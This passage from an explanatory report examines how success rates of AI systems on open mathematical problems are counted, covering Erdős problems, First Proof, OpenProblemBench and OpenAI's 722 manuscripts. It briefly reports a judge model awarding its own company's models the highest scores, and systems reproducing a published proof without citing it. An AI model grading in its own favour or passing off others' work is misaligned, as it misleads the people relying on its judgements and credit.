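Failures add less to the cost here because there are fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average. Its failed attempts usually stopped because they had used the full $50. If all 345 did, the cost per solution was about $127, which is about 13 times the cost of a successful attempt, compared with more than 40 times in the FrontierMath Erdős run.

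A strict checker doesn't help if the statement it checks is wrong. Adamczewski first checked the Opus proofs with an older program, then rechecked them with Comparator, and the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator accepted two proofs that the older program had rejected for lack of computing resources, but it rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. Other mistranslations may remain, since nobody has reviewed all 492 statements, and a mistranslated conjecture is likely to be easier than the original.

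AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 of the same 492 conjectures, or 9%, at a similar cost per successful attempt. It evolves a population of partial proofs, with some models ranking them and others extending them. The simple agent in OEIS Open let one model work with a few tools until it finished or used up its budget, and with Opus it solved more than three times as many. Simple sampling also did well against ShinkaEvolve, but this comparison is less controlled because AlphaProof Nexus used a Gemini model released two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

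Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalised by then. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. The denominator is sound because they attempted every available statement and reported the number. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, because the collection lists parts and variants separately, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one interprets "density". Of the other two, AlphaProof Nexus settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other. The same result could therefore be reported as nine successes or four, depending on whether one counts statements or unambiguously resolved problems.

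The 2.5% is close to Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, but the problems were chosen differently. Bloom chose his conjectures for their difficulty, while the 353 were whichever ones volunteers had formalised, so the similar rates don't mean that the two systems are about equally good.

### Open problems graded by other models

Many open problems are hard to state in Lean, and human referees are expensive, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used AI models as judges in *OpenProblemBench*. They collected 82 unsolved problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven models each submitted one solution per problem. They had up to 12 hours for each solution and no fixed limit on computation. Four models then graded every submission separately.

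GPT-6 Astra did best, with the judges marking an average of 14.0% of the problems as solved. The other six models averaged between 2.4% and 7.0%. The four judges disagreed considerably about Astra, crediting it with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. All four accepted eight of its submissions, and at least one accepted 15, so its success rate could be reported as 10% or 18% from the same gradings.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the judges may make the same mistakes. Li, Hu and colleagues say experts still need to review the solutions. The weaker models' scores are especially doubtful. If a judge wrongly accepted 4% of incorrect submissions, a model that solved nothing would be credited with about three of the 82 problems, which is more than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged.

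GPT-5.6 Sol, the only OpenAI model among the judges, gave both OpenAI models, including itself, the highest totals they received from any judge. It gave each of the other five models the lowest total that model received. It may have been better at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones, or it may have favoured arguments written in a style like its own, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

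Astra's overall success rate also depends on the mix of problems. According to one of the judges, Astra solved 8 of the 36 physics problems but only 1 of the 46 mathematics problems. Li, Hu and colleagues explain that many of the physics problems ask for an extension of a particular construction, while the mathematics problems include broad old conjectures such as Goldbach's. With a few dozen more physics problems of the same kind, Astra's overall rate would have been higher.

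### First Proof: the February 2026 questions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that their contributors have solved but not yet published. Every problem therefore has a known solution that a model is very unlikely to have seen. The length of the solution gives some idea of the problem's difficulty.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions in *First Proof* whose proofs were about five pages or less, and released the answers a week later. They meant it as an experiment rather than a benchmark and had no formal grading scheme. They gave the questions to two public systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, using two different prompts, then commented on the best answer to each question. Only the best answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct.

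The Sociable, a news site, reported that the systems had confidently produced proofs for all ten questions and that two held up. This is true at most of the two systems combined, because on question 6 GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it could not find an answer, while Gemini gave a purported proof that its reader thought probably could not be repaired. Even two out of ten is slightly generous, because some of the other answers to question 9 wrongly stated that what the question asked for does not exist, and a user who asked only once could easily have got one of those.

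OpenAI tried the same ten questions with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) includes all ten of its proofs, which is better practice than publishing only the good ones. OpenAI believed at least five were probably correct. It had also thought its answer to question 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other people's analysis.

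The number of attempts behind each proof is unknown. The model was still in training that week, so staff queried a series of versions, and it solved questions 9 and 10 first. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and after hearing from experts they asked the model to expand parts of some proofs. For some questions they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. OpenAI disclosed all of this and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The five probable successes were the joint work of a changing model and a group of mathematicians over a week, so they are weak evidence of how often any one version of the model would have succeeded alone.

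Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, later said that AI had solved around six to eight of the ten questions, though without formal grading (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Washington Post). The reported totals for the same ten questions were thus two, five, and six to eight. Better models may explain much of the increase, but the higher totals also came with more retrying, more human help or more systems pooled.

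### First Proof: the refereed second batch

The organisers tightened the rules for the second batch. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests themselves, on ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got each problem in a single prompt, and three scaffolds that university teams had built around public models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

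Thirty expert referees graded 39 solutions; one other was lost through a technical fault. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that this is not a 70% score for any one system. Pooling can inflate a total considerably. If four systems each solved 40% of the problems and their successes were unrelated, they would solve 87% between them. Here the pooled total was close to the best system's score but not to the others'. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven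 problems right, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some solutions were close to the line between minor and major revisions.

ProofCouncil mostly uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so comparing it with the plain model gives an idea of what extra computation can achieve. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186 and solved about two more problems than the plain model's run, which cost $117. The $3,186 would have paid for about 27 runs of the plain model. Nobody has tested whether those runs would have included as many correct proofs, and the referees would have had to sort through about 270 solutions instead of ten. ProofCouncil does part of that sorting itself, which is worth paying for when human readers are scarce.

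The choice of problems again put the systems at a disadvantage. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several public models, though not on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers dropped two problems because these trials found results in the literature that quickly led to a solution. None of the models had solved any of the remaining ten. The systems might well have done better on unpublished lemmas that nobody had screened.

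The referees didn't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to turn their reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. The test left out one error-prone system and included only solutions on which the referees agreed. Of roughly 30 solutions, 16 remained, 13 of them flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, since two referees could both pass a solution but give it different grades. Still, a difference of one problem between two systems could easily result from which referees graded them.

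In a third batch in October 2026, five systems attempted ten more problems. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the third batch's results shouldn't be pooled with the second's, because the problems and the scoring had changed.

### Old and new ideas in the accepted solutions

A correct solution to an open problem can still consist almost entirely of known ideas. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a second-batch problem closely related to his own recent theorem on paper Möbius bands. He had reworded it so that a model couldn't simply apply his theorem, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Two didn't cite that paper, and one of these followed it line by line in places, reusing its terminology and labels. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues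 say that a human who submitted such work would be flagged for plagiarism, but the solutions passed because the mathematics was right.

In a similar case, Tammy Kolda, who wrote question 10 of the first batch, thought the best AI answer was better than her own and contained an insight she had missed. She then searched the literature and found the main idea in an existing paper. She knew the subject well enough to make a good guess at what to search for, which most readers of an AI proof couldn't do.

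Other solutions look more original. One system solved a second-batch problem about random processes with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. On a probability problem, ProofCouncil missed the connection to a known conjecture that the human solution depended on, but proved a family of cases that the referees considered new. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of MIT had solved as a postdoc in about two weeks of part-time work.

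Adamczewski and Bloom chose their conjectures partly in the hope that any solution would need important new ideas, but they warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. Astra's proof is surprisingly short. It counts certain orderings of the network's points in two ways and compares the results. This is a standard technique, but nobody had found this way of applying it in more than sixty years, and whether that makes it a new idea is partly a matter of taste. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the hardest of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to the many partial results already published.

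## Public records of AI attempts on Erdős problems

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from a public list, and for about a year companies, students and hobbyists have been trying AI systems on the rest of the list. Nobody set the problems, the number of attempts or the budget in advance. These attempts cover many more problems than the controlled test did, but people are much more likely to report an attempt that worked than one that failed.

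Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom began his list for his own use in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. He put a couple of hundred on a website, chose the most sensible reading where Erdős had been unclear, and kept adding more. He hoped modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. In August 2025 he let visitors comment on each problem, and a community of amateurs and professionals formed around the comments.

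The list of Erdős problems suited AI systems well. It put many unsolved problems in one place, and most of its problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. The problems range from minor curiosities to central questions, so a weak system could solve a few and a strong one would not soon run out. Epoch AI describes the list as something of a central benchmark for AI in mathematics, though a "relatively informal" one. The range of difficulty also makes the claim "AI solves an Erdős problem" ambiguous, because it can describe anything from a student exercise to a major theorem.

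### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Erdős problem #339 looked too simple to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT about it, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then looked for more. Their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems whose published solutions the Erdős problems site had missed, and ten others with notable partial progress in the literature.

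The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The Decoder, a news site, criticised the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either working out an answer or looking one up. Bloom thought GPT-5's literature search was impressive enough without the exaggeration.

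This was an extreme case of literature contamination, in which a solution, or most of it, was already published and available to the model. A model can look the solution up, as GPT-5 did, reproduce an argument it absorbed in training, or apply a published theorem that settles the question almost at once. A literature search usually leaves a trace in the model's log, but recall from training may not, so a log without one can't rule out contamination.

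Contamination is much more common among the successes than among the problems attempted. Suppose a list has 1,000 problems marked open, 20 of which have forgotten solutions in the literature. If a system solves half of those 20 and one in 200 of the other 980, it will report about 15 solutions. Ten of them, or about two thirds, will be for problems whose solutions were already in the literature, although such problems make up only 2% of the list.

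Something similar happened two months later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for #333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to #728, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto has since stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

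He did so as a co-author of a 2026 paper by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, from a project led by Google DeepMind. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* gives several more examples. Problem #397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, although the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians today very rarely duplicate published results like this. They think AI does so often because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when people found them.

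The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called the model's solution to #281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem. An older solution later came to light, but the model's proof was different. The earlier solution refuted the claim that the model had solved an open problem, but did much less to weaken the claim that it had found its own argument.

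### Failures that nobody reports

In a post on 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) called the bias against disclosing negative results one of the biggest obstacles to estimating how often AI tools succeed. A person or company whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to tell anyone. Even if they report the failure, the news is less likely to spread on social media than news of a success.

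A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a share p of attempts succeeds, and that people report every success but only a fraction r of the failures. The share of successes among the reported attempts is then

p / (p + r(1 − p))

If 1.5% of attempts succeed and people report every success but only one failure in 50, successes make up 43% of the reports, nearly 30 times the true rate. If they report one failure in ten, the figure is still 13%.

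Tao returned to the subject that summer in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay based on it, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he complains that people who announce successes often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He rewrites the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks in some fields with some success rate. Two people who fill in each "some" differently can disagree about whether AI can do mathematics and both be right.

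Price asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. He and Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. The finished proof doesn't show how many rounds it took or how the prompts were worded. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who will.

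Up to the spring of 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. With so many people working separately, the total number of attempts is unknown even if each person is honest. If 50 people each try a problem once, with a 1% chance of success each time, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them solves it. Anyone who does can truthfully report solving it in a single attempt, without hearing about the other 49.

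### The wiki and the database of attempts

Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In February 2026, Scientific American cited it as showing that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October. Most of this help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Tao's warning about unreported failures applies to his own wiki too, because volunteers can only record the attempts they hear about.

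The totals on Bloom's list give a rough check on how much has changed.

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |

The number of solved problems rose by 145 in about ten months. In the 20 months before September 2025, Bloom had changed 111 problems from open to solved, so the monthly rate appears to have more than doubled. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but the table can't show how much. The comment pages and the publicity also brought in more people, and some of the newly listed problems may already have had solutions when Bloom added them. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a personal website that charts the same database, cautions that the release dates of AI models can't be used to tell which model, if any, helped with a problem.

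The number of successes is uncertain as well. Tao's essay mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to problem sites such as Bloom's. He expects many of them to be correct, but a substantial number remain unchecked because no expert has volunteered, and several submitters admit that they aren't qualified to check the proofs themselves. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. The number of correct proofs is therefore higher than the number verified and well below the number claimed.

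Volunteer records are most reliable about individual results. They can show that a proof exists, when someone posted it, and whether anyone has since found an older one. Many people read these records, so someone can catch a mistake like the one about #333 within hours. But the records are a poor basis for ranking models, because a model that more people try will have more recorded successes even if it is no better.

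Mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set out to record failures as well as successes. Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, documents models' attempts at problems from Bloom's list and from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Most of the attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. Reviewers can label an attempt as, for example, incorrect, a reproduction of a known result, or a technicality that fits the problem's wording but misses its intent. "Solved" on the site means only that the model claimed a solution, so counting those entries as successes would greatly overestimate the success rate.

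Tao used this database to estimate in January 2026 that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that rate would still yield about six to twelve solutions, which he considered impressive. But the successes were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems, and he saw no sign that the median problem was within reach.

The figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because GPT-6 Astra has since solved several much harder conjectures on the list. It also didn't come from a controlled test. Anyone can submit attempts made by a leading model, so contributors can choose which ones to send in. The site also relies on volunteer reviewers. The database is still much better evidence than social media, because failed attempts can be recorded there.

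### From 700 problems to 13 results

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open, which avoided the problem of scattered attempts. Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical English. The team used its built-in verifier, also a language model, to decide which answers people should read.

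| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers the verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, including partial ones | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Usually a term was ambiguous and Aletheia had not been given the definition that Bloom's site uses. In #75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had written it, but an outside expert realised that Erdős's wording was flawed. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed any of these mismatches.

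Of the 13 useful answers, five pointed to a solution that was already in print. In another four, Aletheia worked out a solution that people later found was already in the literature. The team searched the logs and saw no sign of copying, but accepts that the model may have absorbed the ideas in training. The remaining four were two complete solutions, to #652 and #1051, and two partial ones. The team's experts thought none of the four merited a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

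Feng and colleagues at one point believed they had nine new solutions. The number fell to four as they and outside experts searched the literature and found earlier work or traced its connection to the problems. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. A company that announced its results as soon as the proofs had been checked could therefore have claimed more than twice as many new solutions. Feng and colleagues waited, and on Tao's advice they reported the failures prominently in the paper.

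Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, which is consistent with Tao's estimate, but it isn't a success rate for solving open problems. Nine of the 13 problems were not really open. The 700 also include an unknown number of other problems with forgotten solutions or faulty statements, so nobody knows how many open problems Aletheia attempted. People graded only the answers that the verifier passed. If 2% of the 488 answers it held back were correct and useful, the team missed about ten, compared with the 13 it found.

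The grading and the number of attempts were also somewhat unclear. Four of the five mathematicians who assessed Aletheia's original answer to #1051 accepted it, but the fifth thought one important step lacked rigour, and they could not resolve the disagreement. The published solution comes from another run, which the team had made for a different purpose.

The same project's success rate is 9% (technically correct answers out of 700), 6.5% (useful answers out of the 200 graded) or 0.6% (apparently new solutions out of 700), depending on the measure. The 6.5% is probably the most practical figure. At that rate, a mathematician would have to read about 15 of the answers the verifier passed to find a useful one, and then check whether it was new.

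### Obscure problems and important ones

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have resolved any of them, except perhaps #1051. Trying a whole list of problems selects for easy ones, because a system will solve those first. A reader who hears only that it solved an Erdős problem will probably imagine a typical or even famous one. Carlo Pagano, who worked on the project, told Scientific American that it was important to test AI on problems of broader interest too.

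Bloom considered three to five earlier AI solutions comparable in calibre to Epoch AI's benchmark. That is few compared with the roughly 100 problems that AI had helped to mark as solved by February, even allowing for the many whose solutions were already in the literature.

The clearest exception to this obscurity is #90, the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős made a conjecture about it in 1946, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a human had submitted it.

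Many people had thought about this problem, so it wasn't obscure, and repeated tries by a weak generator are unlikely to explain such a proof. The number of failures matters here mainly for predicting how often the model could produce another proof like it.

Counting published papers has the same problem as counting announcements. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects claims from preprints to have solved open problems with AI, many of them about Erdős problems. It treats these claims as evidence of the kinds of problems people claim to have solved, not as a definitive count of problems AI has solved. One entry, a disproof of a conjecture from 1979, lists five models from three companies, so readers can't tell from the list alone which model produced the decisive idea.

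*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, July 2026) describes a project that selected problems in two ways. The problems concerned Banach spaces, which are mostly infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. Software searched preprints for open questions that looked narrow enough to attack, and AI agents tried to answer them. Many such questions are loose ends that an author left in a paper, so they resemble the more obscure problems on Bloom's list. When more of the answers passed checking than expected, the project also took on harder problems that mathematicians had picked for their importance.

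The paper presents five results of this harder kind. One concerns vectors of length one in an infinite-dimensional space with complex coordinates. Mathematicians knew that one can always find infinitely many that are more than one unit apart, even if multiplying a vector by a complex number of size one doesn't count as moving it. They didn't know whether the distances could all exceed one by the same fixed margin, and the new proof shows they can. Two specialists in the field proposed four of the five problems, which makes it less likely that the project picked easy targets.

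These five results are better evidence of mathematical ability than many solved curiosities would be, but they don't give a success rate. Acuaviva and Acuaviva acknowledge that they had no fixed protocol or computing budget. The models could return to a problem and build on earlier partial answers, and the two mathematicians chose which outputs to promote. They also chose the field because they could check the proofs by reading them instead of using Lean. The same software might have produced just as many correct proofs in a field neither of them knew, but they could not have told which ones to report.

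## Company announcements and the attempts behind them

Nobody can count all the failed attempts at Erdős problems, because so many people made them separately. But a company that tests its own model has logs of every problem and every run, so it can publish the number of failures. OpenAI announced mathematical results from unreleased models in May, August, September and October 2026, and what it disclosed about the attempts varied widely.

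### One counterexample in May and ten results in August

The May result was the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says the counterexample turned up during an evaluation of an unreleased model. An evaluation normally covers many problems, so this was presumably one success among an unknown number of failures. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says professional mathematicians then found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning, extracted the important parts and rewrote them as a shorter proof. How much credit the mathematicians deserve depends on whether the model had presented the counterexample as its answer or passed over it on the way to something else.

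Bloom, who read the model's full output, thought the model succeeded partly through patience. Most people had tried to prove the conjecture, while the model kept extending known techniques in search of a counterexample. All of this happened within one attempt, so the persistence can be credited to the model. By August, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that built on the result. Those papers are good evidence that the result mattered, however many other problems the model failed to solve.

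The August announcement presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra. The problems came from fields including sphere packing, group theory and quantum complexity, and OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. The model also wrote a Lean proof for each. Human Progress reproduces a more cautious wording of the same announcement, in which each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem, so some of the ten may not be fully solved.

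OpenAI estimated the cost at roughly $2,000 for "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", an average of about $200 per problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, misread this total as the cost of each solution. OpenAI used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra later went on sale at about twice those prices, so the same tokens would now cost nearer $4,000. The estimate also seems to leave out the cost of writing the manuscripts and translating the proofs into Lean afterwards.

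It certainly leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. Willison noticed this at once, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems. The company did not disclose how many there were or what they cost. If every problem cost $200 whether or not the model solved it, ten solutions from 20 problems would cost $400 each, and ten solutions from 1,000 problems would cost $20,000 each. In both cases, OpenAI could truthfully have published a cost of $2,000 by counting only the ten problems the model solved.

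### The search behind the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. This time the company included the failures when it reported how much computing it had used. According to a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The whole effort therefore used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the successful part, a much smaller ratio than in FrontierMath Erdős.

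The small ratio is weak evidence of how often such a search would work, because OpenAI kept changing the search. OpenAI says it moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution of a related problem about the Euler equations. It also switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. Different groups of agents tried different approaches, and OpenAI used its programming agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful insights for later prompts. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. The 88 hours up to the solution are best seen as one large attempt, with many rounds of selection and a model that changed partway through. The failures on the other problems are also weak evidence, because OpenAI took the agents off those problems.

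OpenAI also had help choosing where to search. It started after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, as saying that everyone expected this problem to be the next one solved. Knowing that a solution is within reach can help a search a lot, as it did when AlphaEvolve's users told it how large a construction was possible.

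According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. Neither a Lean proof nor a count of attempts can settle the dispute, which is about where the ideas came from. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it.

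Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model, in training only since 28 August, had solved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". OpenAI had not yet named the problems, so nobody outside the company could check the solutions or judge how hard the problems were.

### 372 groups of results from 4,000 problems

OpenAI released the details on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts sorted into 372 groups, which it called result families. It also disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. This was the first of these announcements to include a count of the problems tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the groups claim a full solution and another 27% solve special cases. The table compares three possible counts of successes with the 4,000 problems.

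| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A group that claims a full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A group with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

None of these is a proper success rate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a group can include consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs of one result. A group may therefore answer several of the 4,000 problems, or several groups may come from the same problem.

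The published results are also only those OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the model also solved some minor problems, they count among the 4,000 but not among the successes, so the percentages in the table are too low. For example, if OpenAI held back as many full solutions as it published, the true share of full solutions would be about 12%.

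There is some indirect evidence of this filter. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, a list that AI systems ranked. If each group answers one problem, the model had a success rate of at least 18% on that list, compared with about 8% on the rest. Famous problems are unlikely to be easier, so OpenAI probably published nearly everything on them, including partial progress, and only the better results on obscure ones.

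It is also unclear how many tries each problem got. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. If this means one attempt per problem (k = 1), the main selection was among problems. But the statement would also be true if OpenAI gave the same prompt to ten agents and published the best answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating claims of single-try success as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

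OpenAI presumably tested its prompts before settling on one. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction to the model to resolve each problem even if it is "open". This instruction may well have taken some trial and error, since Barreto and Price had to experiment with how they described open problems to GPT-5.2.

The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each published group cost about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000, and each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. The FrontierMath Erdős run falls within that last range, at about $10,000 per solution, but the two sets of problems are too different to conclude that the models are equally good. The cost of the October failures is also a guess, and it may be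 higher than the cost of the successes, because a model that finds no proof may keep working until it reaches its limit.

### The earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but point out that it is lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Their source for the 45% figure is second-hand, a post on X under the name Elliot Glazer. The post's identification number dates it to about 23 September, two days after OpenAI claimed more than 100 solutions, so the 45% probably refers to that claim.

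If the inference is right, OpenAI had tried roughly 220 problems by the time it had solved 100. The other 3,780 problems would then have produced about 270 of the October groups, a rate of 7%. The rate could have fallen from 45% to 7% without the model becoming worse, because the first problems may have been ones that OpenAI's staff expected the model to solve, and the September count may have included minor results that the company later left out. Either percentage could mislead someone who wanted to know how the model would do on their own problem.

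### Withdrawals, repairs and Lean proofs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

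The 17 affected manuscripts are only 2.4% of the total, but the company found them in just a few days of checking its own work. Errors can also spread between manuscripts that depend on one another. The claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If either is wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

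The share of results with Lean proofs has risen. At first, 127 of the 372 results (34%) had them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported the same percentage and the same three withdrawals on 29 November. Leech and colleagues also warn that nobody has confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems. Such mismatches had already caused problems with Erdős's wording and the sequence conjectures.

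Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, though some of those without Lean proofs may contain serious errors. Even if one in ten of the roughly 216 groups without Lean proofs were beyond repair, the overall rate would fall only slightly, to 350 groups, or 8.8% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI's choices about which results to publish and how to count partial ones probably affect the rate more than mistakes in the proofs do.

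Errors, relevance and readability matter far more to someone who wants to use a particular result. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better than AI slop would.

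### Ten accepted solutions out of 21
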